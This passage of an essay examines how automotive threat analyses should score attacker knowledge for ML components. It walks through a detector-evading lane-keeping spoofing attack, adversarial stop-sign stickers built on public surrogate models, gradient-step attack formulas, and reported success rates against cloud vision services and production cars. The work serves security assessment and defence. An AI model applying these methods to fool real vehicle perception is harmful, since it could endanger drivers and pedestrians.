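Here y is the sideways position, and x contains the steering command and the turning rate. The fitted coefficients are a, b and c, and e is the prediction error. The attacker records τ, the error size that only 1 percent of normal samples exceed. During the attack, the attacker sends the predicted position plus a false shift that grows gradually to 8τ, or about 1.1 metres. Each false value follows plausibly from the one before, so the filter includes the shift in its estimate. The controller then corrects for the false shift and steers the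 car out of its lane.

The other attacker uses the maker's own equations and filter settings instead of the fitted model. The seven detectors are five neural networks, a statistical test on the filter's errors and a check for missing messages. Ud din and Ahmed set each to give false alarms on 1 percent of normal samples. They ran the attacks during a lane change, a manoeuvre absent from both the attacker's recordings and the detectors' training data.

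| Result | Recorded traffic only | Design data |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest distance off line | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Time outside the lane, out of 9.6 s | 9.21 s | 9.20 s |
| Highest alarm rate of any monitor | 2.4% | 2.2% |

The design data brought no measurable advantage. Cruder attacks moved the car much further but were detected. Freezing the reported position, for instance, sent the car 64 metres off course and set off one of the detectors on 66 percent of samples.

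Theory explains why the two attackers did equally well. In a linear system like this one, the prediction error of a good enough fit converges to the error that the Kalman filter computes, so recorded traffic already contains what the attacker would have taken from the design files. The estimate of τ was within 1 percent of the true value. No comparable result guarantees that a surrogate network will make the same mistakes as a hidden sign recogniser. The experiment also doesn't measure how much secret weights hinder an attacker, because its only neural networks are the detectors, and neither attacker has their weights.

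The evasion of those detectors is weaker evidence for a default of public than it seems, because ud din and Ahmed used the detectors' alarm rates to set the attack. They chose the multiple of 8 because it was the largest at which two of the detectors stayed near their normal alarm rates, and a real attacker would not see those alarms. The car's distance off line grows linearly with the multiple and reaches 4.60 metres at 32, so the car leaves its lane only above a multiple of about 5.5. An attacker who knew nothing about the detectors would have to guess a value between roughly 5.5 and 8.

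Knowledge accounts for only 7 of the 13 points separating the two ratings, and time and expertise account for 3 each. Ud din and Ahmed justify the lower scores for time and expertise by noting that fitting a time series is a standard procedure and requires no search for a vulnerability. They do not explain why the work should take longer with design data. The next table starts from the attack with design data and lowers its scores to those of the other version, one or more at a time.

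| Scores lowered | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Low |
| Knowledge | 14 | Medium |
| Time and expertise | 15 | Medium |
| Knowledge and either time or expertise | 11 | High |
| All three | 8 | High |

Lowering the knowledge score alone does not bring the rating to high, which is a caution for anyone who adopts the default. An attacker who holds the design data could ignore it and fit the time series instead, so their lowest-scoring attack also scores 8. An analyst who takes a white-box method from the literature and changes only its knowledge score to 0 still counts all the time and skill that method requires, and may still underrate the threat. Breier and Hou guard against this by checking whether a simpler path leads to the same harm.

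Because the harm is severe, a carmaker using the usual risk-value threshold of 3 would have to act under any of these ratings.

The experiment also covers only one function of one simulated vehicle, and its results are averages over three random seeds. The attacker can already write to the vehicle's network, which adds 4 points for window of opportunity in both versions. A carmaker whose network is hard to reach would add more points. Authenticating the messages should stop this form of the attack, even if the carmaker published all its design data.

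### Who has to prove that the secret matters

The main objection to the default is that some attacks do need inside information. Replacing 11 points with 0 can raise a rating by two bands. An attack that scores 9 on the other factors goes from low to high, even though it may be impossible without stealing the weights. If many attacks move up this way, the carmaker can no longer tell which to deal with first, and may spend money guarding against an unlikely theft that it should have spent on stopping an easier attack.

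Supporters answer that the burden of proof belongs to whoever claims the protection, partly because the maker is better placed to test it. The maker has the weights and the camera, so it can run an attack twice, once with the weights and once with only what an outsider could obtain. If the attack succeeds with the weights and fails without them, the maker has evidence that attackers need them. It would still have to show that it controls access to the weights and that an attacker cannot extract them from a donor unit. The site audits that smart-card evaluators require would help show that access is controlled, but not whether the attack needs the weights.

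It is harder to settle how much testing should count as proof. No maker can show that every possible surrogate will fail. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because one successful attack is enough to refute it. They say that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and that evaluators should adapt attacks to the specific defence and try as hard as they can to break it. A supplier that hopes to earn 11 points has little reason to try that hard, so someone independent should at least review the tests. The result would also be provisional. Under the method of Breier and Hou, a newly published attack on the same family of components reopens the assessment. For models, a new way of building surrogates would have to reopen it too.

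The maker does not have to test every secret this thoroughly, and it can skip testing where points for secrecy could not change the rating. Elsewhere it could follow Breier and Hou and require more evidence where the potential harm is greater. If a camera only displays the speed limit to the driver and the harm from a misread sign is moderate, a summary of the tests could be enough. If the camera's output can make the car brake or accelerate, the carmaker should see the full results before it accepts any points for secrecy.

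## The case for rating whatever the easiest working attack needs

Rating knowledge as public by default gives every attack on the camera the same knowledge score, even though only some attacks may need the network's weights. Supporters of a third view rate knowledge separately for each attack path. The analyst lists every path to the same harm, scores each for the information the attacker would use, and tests which paths work. The threat then takes the rating of the most feasible working path.

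For the misread stop sign, the list has at least four entries:

| Path | What the attacker uses | Points for knowledge | Where the other effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack with stolen weights | The carmaker's own weights | 11 | Time and skill to compute the sticker |
| Transfer attack | A public model and public pictures of signs | 0 | Time and skill to prepare a surrogate and compute the sticker |
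| Query attack | The answers of a camera the attacker can operate | 0 | Time, and access to the camera |
| Extraction from a donor unit | Weights read out of a camera the attacker bought | 0 | Time, hardware skill and equipment |

An attacker who extracts the weights from a purchased camera gets the same file as someone who steals it. This attack path still scores 0 for knowledge, because the information comes from a product on open sale. The work of extracting the weights already counts under time, expertise and equipment, so adding 11 points for knowledge would count it twice.

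If tests show that only the stolen weights produce a working sticker, the carmaker keeps its 11 points. If a public model does just as well, those points no longer affect the rating of the threat.

### When one path makes another irrelevant

Breier and Hou define a relation between paths that lets an analyst discard some of them before assigning any points. Let C(P) be the set of harms that path P can cause, and let v(P) list the levels of time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. Then P′ dominates P if

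C(P′) ⊇ C(P), and v(P′) ≤ v(P) on every factor.

Path P′ causes at least as much harm as path P and is no harder in any respect. A rating method that never raises feasibility when a factor gets harder must rate P′ at least as feasible as P. Since the threat takes the rating of its most feasible path, P cannot change the result while P′ exists. This depends only on the order of the levels, so it holds whether a well-kept secret scores 11 points or 5.

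The two lane-keeping attacks of ud din and Ahmed fit the definition. By their scores, the attack built from recorded traffic caused the same harm as the one that used design data and was no harder on any factor. It therefore dominates the design-data attack, so the 7 points for that data don't affect the final rating.

A transfer attack often dominates a white-box attack because, once attackers have a network on their own computer, they do the same calculation whether they stole it or downloaded it. The transfer attack also needs no extra access to the car. In the usual research setting, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes, the attacker sends no queries to the target while building the attack. Suppose either sticker takes an expert up to a week with standard equipment and easy access to the road sign. The white-box path then scores 1 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 19, which is medium, and the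 transfer path scores 1 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, which is high.

The transfer path no longer dominates if it causes less harm or takes longer. It causes less harm if, for instance, its sticker fools the camera only from two metres away, after the car should have braked. The definition has no term for the chance of success, so the analyst has to convert a low success rate into extra time or access. If few stickers carry over and the attacker needs five weeks to find one that does, elapsed time rises from 1 point to 17. The transfer path then totals 24, which is a low feasibility rating, and the white-box path becomes the more feasible of the two at 19, so the secrecy of the weights does affect the rating.

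Query attacks dominate less often, because the attacker makes up for the missing information with time and access. Suppose an expert needs three weeks, moderate access to a car, and specialised equipment to show the camera images and record its answers, for a total of 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18. This path is easier than the white-box path on knowledge but harder on time, access and equipment, so neither dominates and the analyst has to compare the sums. Here 18 and 19 both mean medium feasibility. A donor unit would cut the access points from 4 to 1, since the attacker would need only to reach the road sign, and the total of 15 would still be medium. If the search took more than a month, the total would be at least 28 even with the donor unit, which means very low feasibility.

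Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if a security control within the product would block the easier path or make it harder. For example, an open debug port may expose a key that an attacker could also recover by laboriously measuring the chip's power consumption. The maker should close the port first and then reconsider the measurement. A carmaker could similarly retrain its network until stickers designed using public models stop working. The white-box path might then be the easiest one left, and restricting access to the weights would start to matter.

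Dominance is inherent if no such control exists. One of Breier and Hou's examples is a fault attack that only makes a control unit restart. An attacker who can reach that unit's network can silence it just as well by flooding the network with messages, which the protocol permits. Similarly, a layman can cover a stop sign with a rubbish bag in a minute, which seems to dominate every sticker if the only harm is that the car fails to stop. But drivers and road crews notice a covered sign, while a sticker may stay up for months or turn a low speed limit into a high one. Breier and Hou accept the argument only where the consequences are the same. A carmaker could also store the positions of stop signs in a map, which would make the dominance remediable.

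### Finding an attack and repeating it

The easiest working attack may be to repeat one that somebody else found. Evaluators using the Joint Interpretation Library's smart-card guidance score finding an attack, called identification, separately from repeating it, called exploitation. Identification includes showing that the attack works on the product. For exploitation, evaluators assume that a different person follows the first attacker's instructions. They add the two scores, but must not award points again in exploitation for information needed for identification.

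The sticker that an insider designs with the secret weights, and that anyone can then print, shows why the rule matters. The smart-card point values, applied to this case for illustration, give the following totals:

| Factor | Finding it with the weights | Finding it with a public model | Repeating it from a published image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under a week, 2 | under a week, 2 | under a day, 3 |
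| Expertise | expert, 5 | expert, 5 | layman, 0 |
| Knowledge | critical+, 9 | public, 0 | public, 0 |
| Access to units | fewer than 10, 0 | fewer than 10, 0 | fewer than 10, 0 |
| Equipment | standard, 1 | standard, 1 | standard, 2 |
| Sum | 17 | 8 | 5 |

The insider's attack scores 22 over both phases. If that were the easiest attack, the product would count as resistant to attackers with enhanced-basic potential. The attack from a public model scores 13, which earns the product no resistance rating. If an evaluator counted the weights again in the exploitation phase, when the attack is repeated, the product would receive the highest resistance rating, because the guidance has no number for critical+ information in that phase and treats such an attack as impractical. Yet anyone with a printer could repeat the attack.

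The guidance applies a similar rule to methods. Once the certification bodies consider a new type of attack mature, the time and expertise that went into inventing it no longer count for points. On this reasoning, an analyst should give points only for adapting a published way of computing stickers to the camera, not for inventing it.

Adding the phases still leaves a problem once the image is online, because the next attacker skips identification. According to Breier and Hou, analysts using ISO/SAE 21434 judge elapsed time by what experts know at the time of the rating, so a publication can change the rating abruptly. In one of their hardware examples, an electromagnetic fault attack on a start-up check scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker and 11 (high feasibility) for someone who repeats it.

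An analyst who rates the easiest attack that works today would include the work of finding a sticker until somebody publishes one, and would then have to rate an attack that copies it. The carmaker would have to watch for published stickers for as long as the cars are in use. If it cannot retrain and update the network quickly, it would be safer to rate the copying attack from the start.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

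To find out whether the transfer path works, the carmaker has to test its own network with attacks built on surrogates, and there are far too many possible surrogates to try them all. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that complete coverage is infeasible because adversarial examples fill large connected regions of the space of possible inputs, which nobody can practically map. An attack transfers where the regions of two models overlap, so they suggest testing with some surrogates that resemble the target and some that do not, in the hope that the two kinds cover different regions.

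They measure resemblance by centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester shows both networks the same set of images and records how strongly the units in a layer respond. For each network, the tester builds a matrix of how similar the responses to every pair of images are. If one network responds to two speed-limit signs in nearly the same way and to a stop sign quite differently, CKA checks whether the other network groups them alike. With K and L as the two matrices,

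CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two patterns depend on each other. The result runs from 0 to 1. Because the method compares relations between images, the layers need not be the same size. It does require the target's internal responses, so the maker can select surrogates in this way but an outsider cannot.

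Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar at about 0.55 or above and as dissimilar at about 0.35 or below. They ask for more than two surrogates, including at least one from each group, and consider five or more better. They propose this method without testing it and say the thresholds should be adjusted to the application.

The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 public image-recognition networks. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are therefore about two standard deviations from the mean, and a carmaker may find few or no public networks that qualify as similar to its own. The most similar pair, at 0.57, was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks with different designs.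 Klause and Bunzel also tried a variant that compares only layers at similar depths. Its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and were high for networks of the same family, which makes it easier to sort candidates. For this variant, Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.7 and 0.45.

It is less clear that CKA predicts transfer. Cox and Bunzel cite the earlier study by Klause and Bunzel as evidence that it does, but in that study, no attack's success correlated consistently with similarity across networks. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers predicted success well for some attacks, but those attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on every network, so there was little variation to predict.

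A surrogate's own resistance to attack may not predict how well attacks transfer from it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of this with one surrogate from each tenth of a ranking of 68 defended models. The correlations with transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which the study treats as no relationship, although about ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Until someone finds a better guide to choosing surrogates, using varied ones is a sensible precaution, and CKA is one way to check that they vary.

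### Estimating success from published attacks

A firm can also start from attacks that others have already tried. *FRAME* ranks attacks on a machine-learning system by combining a questionnaire about the system with success rates from the research literature. The system's owner answers for one type of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores, between 0 and 1, of all the conditions the attack requires. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. With F as this rescaled feasibility and R as the published success rate, the likelihood is L = F × R. FRAME calculates it separately for digital attacks, which alter the data, and physical attacks, which alter the scene. The risk score is

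S = 10 × I × [1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)],

where I is the impact. Suppose a sticker attack has F = 0.6 and R = 0.5 in physical form, and F = 0.1 and R = 0.9 in digital form. The likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.09, which combine to 0.363. With an impact of 0.9, the score is about 3.3 out of 10. (The impact should be 1 − Π(1 − s), where s is the severity of each kind of harm. The formula as published lacks the first "1 −", so worse harm would lower the score.)

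FRAME scores the attacker's knowledge in separate entries and includes them in the scores it multiplies. A lack of knowledge can also rule an attack out. FRAME sets the score of a white-box attack to zero unless the attacker knows the model completely or the system gives full access to its workings. It also removes attacks that need confidence scores if the system returns only final decisions. Other attacks that could cause the same harm stay on the list.

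In one trial, FRAME assessed a shop's system for ranking product reviews against an attacker posing as a buyer. None of the five highest-ranked attacks was white-box. The top two were a query attack, at 5.98, and a transfer attack from a surrogate trained on similar reviews, at 5.59.

Treating a white-box attack as impossible goes further than adding 11 points, because it excludes an attacker who has stolen the weights. The owner would have to assess that case separately. The published success rates also come from other systems. If FRAME finds no close match, it averages over looser ones, and the language model that extracted the records from papers was about 80 percent accurate in a check of 50. In the evaluation, system owners and three specialists agreed with the rankings for six systems but did not test them by attacking the systems. The specialists also asked for a question about how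 many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may expose an attacker who sends many. FRAME is therefore more useful for deciding which paths to test first than for showing that a path works.

### What a failed test leaves open

Critics of this view object that a test covers only the surrogates somebody tried. Suppose a carmaker picks five at random from all those an attacker might use, and none produces a working sticker. Even if 45 percent of the possible surrogates would work, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The carmaker would need 59 straight failures to show with the same confidence that no more than 5 percent would work.

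The choice of surrogates also matters in practice. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) used 60 detectors of manipulated faces as surrogates for attacking one another. Attacks from the average surrogate succeeded on 7 or 20 percent of images, depending on the attack method. The success rate rose to 64 percent when they counted an image as vulnerable if an attack from any one of many surrogates worked, even though they left out surrogates that shared the target's base architecture or had been trained on all of its training data. They describe this figure as an upper bound, since an attacker without feedback from the target would not know which altered image to use. But an attacker with a donor camera could test each sticker on it before going out to the road.

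Supporters reply that this is a reason to test better. The carmaker should report both the best and the average result over a varied set of surrogates, and should test combinations such as a surrogate plus a donor unit. It should record a failure as "no working transfer attack found". These steps improve the evidence, but failures still cannot prove that no surrogate works. The list of paths may also be incomplete, and a missing path can make the rating too low but never too high.

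Tests can also make an attack look easier than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a permissive test can overestimate genuine transfer, and adds stricter tests that require the attack to produce one chosen wrong answer. For the car, the tester should define success by the harm on the attack path. A sticker that makes the camera confuse two kinds of parking sign is no evidence that an attacker can make the car run a stop sign.

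A more practical objection is the amount of work that testing takes. The Joint Interpretation Library allows about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch, and a small camera supplier may not have the staff for anything similar. Supporters answer that the rating depends only on the most feasible path, so the supplier can begin with the easiest test and stop as soon as one working path rates high. If an attack using a downloaded model already works, the supplier doesn't need to estimate how hard the weights are to steal. One set of results can also serve every carmaker that buys the same camera and software, and Breier and Hou accept tests from any party if they can be reviewed.

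These savings are greatest for suppliers whose cameras fail early in testing. A supplier with a robust network has to keep testing, because only a long series of failed attacks supports a lower rating. If it cannot afford that, it can score knowledge as public and accept a rating that may be too high.

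## Do attacks built on a substitute model work on a hidden one?

All three ways of scoring knowledge depend on how often an attack computed on one network also fools another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported success rates from a few percent to almost 100 percent, depending on the two models and the data. Later work has explained much of this variation.

### Computing the attack

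The attacker chooses a surrogate f′ that does roughly the same job as the target f, takes an image x with the correct answer y, and looks for the altered image

x* = argmax L(f′(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's output moves away from the correct answer. ε is the most that any single pixel may change, and researchers often set it to 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

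The attacker usually approaches x* in small steps. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the harmful direction:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f′(x(t)), y))],

where Π trims any change that exceeds the limit. The attacker then shows the finished image to the target. The attack has transferred if f, which handled x correctly, gets x* wrong.

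With a sticker, the attacker can instead use any colours, but only inside its outline. The attacker averages the loss over many distances and angles so that the sticker still works in front of a moving camera.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many such methods on one surrogate, the image classifier ResNet-50, with a limit of 16 levels. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

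| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Taking ten steps instead of one makes the attack almost perfect on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but worse on every other network, because the extra steps exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) attributes this to the gradients of the surrogate and the target, which point in increasingly different directions after some initial steps. Momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, reduces the problem.

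The attacker knew equally little about the targets in all four rows, so the range in success on ViT, from 7.5 to 46.3 percent, comes from the choice of method. Because the code is public, a rater may not need to count this difference at all, but if they do, it belongs under expertise.

### Why networks share weaknesses

An early explanation for why attacks transfer between models was that neural networks behave almost like linear functions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions instead of lying at scattered points, and that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. This did not account for all the shared mistakes in the paper's experiments.

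Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for an explanation in the data instead. Images contain what they call non-robust features, patterns that predict the right answer well but that people do not notice and a tiny change can reverse. For example, a faint texture along the rim might distinguish stop signs from other signs in most photographs. Training a network for accuracy encourages it to use that texture. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), such features can account for much, if not all, of the accuracy of networks on some standard image collections.

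On this account, an attacker who reverses the texture fools any network that relies on it. Keeping the weights secret does not hide the texture, because it is in the photographs, including a rival's photographs of the same signs.

Two networks need not agree exactly for an attack to carry over, because each image has many harmful directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimates how many of them are at right angles to one another. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that a change of length ε must raise the loss by at least γ to count as harmful. To a first approximation, a direction qualifies if the cosine of its angle with g is at least γ/(ε‖g‖). The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most

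k = (ε‖g‖/γ)²

of them. (The paper's verbal summary has the roles of γ and ε reversed.) A network with a steep loss has many such directions, and a survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reports that a large percentage of those found also worked on a second model.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of an attack's effect carries over. Let ĝ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g that of the target's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g. The attacker does not know g, so moves as far as the limit allows along ĝ, which gives δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The increase in the target's loss is then

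Δ ≈ ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights has ĝ = g, so cos θ is 1 and the increase is ε‖g‖. Knowing the weights therefore multiplies the effect by 1/cos θ.

In the formula, ‖g‖ is the target's own sensitivity, which the maker can reduce through training but not through secrecy. Secrecy affects only cos θ, because the attacker has to use a gradient that points in a somewhat different direction from the target's. The two gradients do not have to be closely aligned for the attack to work. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large is typically about 0.003. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's is therefore nearly 40 times as effective as random noise of the same length.

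Keeping the weights secret also matters more for a robust network than for a fragile one. Suppose cos θ is 0.25 and people notice any change longer than 6 units. If an attacker with the weights needs a change of length 1 to fool a fragile network, an attacker with only the surrogate needs about 4, and people notice neither change. If the attacker with the weights needs a change of length 3 to fool a robust network, the attacker with the surrogate needs about 12, which people would notice.

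This reasoning holds for small changes or nearly linear networks, so it may not apply to a conspicuous sticker, which is a large change. Demontis and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the target. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's.

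### From first reports to commercial services

Researchers have known that attacks can transfer between models since they began studying adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports that a fairly large fraction of adversarial examples computed on one network also fooled networks with different layers or starting weights, and even networks trained on entirely different images.

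Three years later, researchers tried this on services that companies offered over the internet. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84 percent of the adversarial images, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96 and 89 percent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the substitute and the target need not use the same technique. Amazon's service used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network.

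These figures are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a company's own closely guarded model. The researchers attacked models they had set up in their own accounts, and trained their surrogates on those models' answers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data, unlike Google's ready-made Cloud Vision.

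*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a harder test, on the image-labelling service Clarifai.com. The researchers knew nothing about the service's models or training data. They ran targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong answer and had rarely transferred between models before. An untargeted attack can push the image away from the correct answer in any direction, but a targeted attack has to reach one particular answer, and the direction that leads there on the substitute model may lead elsewhere on the target.

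The remedy was to compute the attack on several surrogates at once, because a change that has to fool all of them cannot rely on the quirks of one. With a single surrogate, 57 percent of the images made Clarifai give irrelevant labels, and with an ensemble of them, 76 percent did. But only 18 percent of the images made with the ensemble received a label close to the one the attacker chose. An attacker can therefore more easily make a car miss a stop sign than make it read the sign as a speed limit of 80.

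### Sixty detectors attacking one another

These early tests varied the surrogate, the target and the data together, so they could not show which similarities made an attack transfer. Mamede and colleagues separated these influences by training 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones (the base network designs that developers adapt to a task), two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They used each detector as a surrogate against the other 59, which gives 3,540 surrogate-target pairs for each attack.

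The attacker tried to pass off a manipulated picture as genuine by changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The team altered 2,000 pictures with two attacks: AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which averages each step over slight rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table gives the mean success rate in percent.

| Where the altered picture comes from | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
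|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 99.78 | 99.96 | – |
| Another detector, averaged over all 59 | 7.21 | 19.52 | – |
| The best for each picture, leaving out detectors with the target's backbone or all its training data | 29.71 | 62.59 | 64.48 |
| The best for each picture, from all 59 | 91.90 | 90.01 | 96.37 |

The 64.48 percent comes from choosing among 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the target's training data. With two attacks per surrogate, there are 60 or 80 versions of every picture. The figure is an upper bound because an attacker who cannot test the versions on the target would have to guess which one works.

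Trying more versions helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. About a third of the pictures withstood every version, whereas only about 5 percent would withstand 60 versions that each had an independent 5 percent chance of success. An attacker who needs one particular picture to work may therefore fail however many surrogates they use.

A rater can use both the average and the upper bound, but for different attackers. The average of 7 to 20 percent fits someone who puts up a single untested sticker. Someone who can first try a whole batch on a donor camera comes closer to the upper bound of 64 percent. If the batch takes an expert up to a month instead of a week, with standard equipment and easy access to the road sign, elapsed time rises from 1 point to 4 and the total from 8 to 11, which is still high feasibility. If the tests also need specialised equipment, the total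 is 15, which is medium feasibility.

The percentages themselves may not apply to a sign recogniser. Many of the detectors were weak. They averaged 75 on mixed manipulations and 63 on pictures from another source, on a scale from 50 (guessing) to 100, and an attack can probably overturn an uncertain judgement more easily than a confident one. The detectors also choose between only two answers, and Mamede and colleagues altered image files, not physical objects. They trained each combination once, so they could not measure how much attack success varies between training runs of the same design.

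The surrogates behind the 64 percent could also share the target's pretraining, which mattered a great deal, so the figure does not describe an attacker whose surrogate has nothing in common with the target. For a car camera, this restriction is less severe than it sounds, because developers often start from pretrained networks that anyone can download.

### Cloud services and cars on sale

Deployed systems have usually been harder to fool than research models. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and ran each on the same 200 images, producing 36,000 altered images per task. The first two numeric columns show percentages averaged over the settings.

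| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Correct label missing after random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

The averages show what an attacker could expect from picking a setting at random. An attacker can do better by choosing the right algorithm, since the one-step attack made services miss the correct label about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack, a more elaborate method that makes the smallest change it can. No surrogate design was reliably best, including the simplest and the deepest networks. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, the averages were between 3 and 12 percent on the three services that offered it.

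The last column casts doubt on how much of this success was transfer. For that column, Mao and colleagues randomly brightened or darkened each pixel by a tenth of the full range, and used the surrogate only to check whether the result fooled it. This noise did better than the average of the computed attacks on all four services. They conclude that the overall size of a change matters more than the largest change to any one pixel. The result also suggests that part of the success came from spoiling the picture, which hardly requires a surrogate.

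Tests on commercial cars come closest to the case of the sign-recognising camera. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on such a system, using printed signs that consistently fooled a production car. It left open whether the same attack would work on other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, computed each on two public surrogate models, and applied them to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on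 a sunny rooftop car park.

The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The overall attack success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, with different attacks and surrogates.

Laboratory results poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. One of the two perfect results came from the attack with the lowest published rate, 18.9 percent. An analyst who applies a published success rate to a particular car could greatly overestimate or underestimate the attack's chance of working.

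Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains many of the failures. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars remembered it for at least a minute until they had driven past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the camera might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works at each with an independent probability of 0.9, it hides the sign throughout 35 percent of the time. Making the car see a sign that is not there is easier, because one success is enough. With a probability of 0.1 at each of the ten moments, the car registers the false sign 65 percent of the time.

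Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the car that missed the stop sign has a memory for stop signs, and the only car without one resisted all six attacks.

More importantly for the knowledge factor, memory hinders an attacker who has the weights just as it hinders one who does not. When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for memory in their calculations, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported level of about 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even with full knowledge of the target. They could not run the comparison on the road because they had no access to the cars' model weights. The 28 failures therefore show that these cars resist these stickers, but not that the stickers would have worked if the attacker had known the weights, which giving 11 points for knowledge assumes.

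Against the car that failed, a published attack computed on a public surrogate hid the stop sign on every run. Points for the secrecy of that car's network would not reflect any work the attacker had to do.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

The attacks on the cars used ordinary surrogates. More recent work finds that networks hardened against attack can be much better surrogates. Developers usually harden a network through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them.

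*Defense That Attacks* covers 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. It compares the two versions using small networks as surrogates and larger ones as targets, with a limit of 16 levels. The figures are the targets' accuracy under attack, in percent, so a low number means a successful attack.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
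| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Hardened targets were most resistant to attacks built on ordinary surrogates and least resistant to attacks built on hardened ones. This fits the account of non-robust features. Adversarial training forces a network to rely on sturdier patterns, such as the shape of an object, which other networks are more likely to use too. An attack on a hardened network therefore has to disturb patterns that other networks also rely on.

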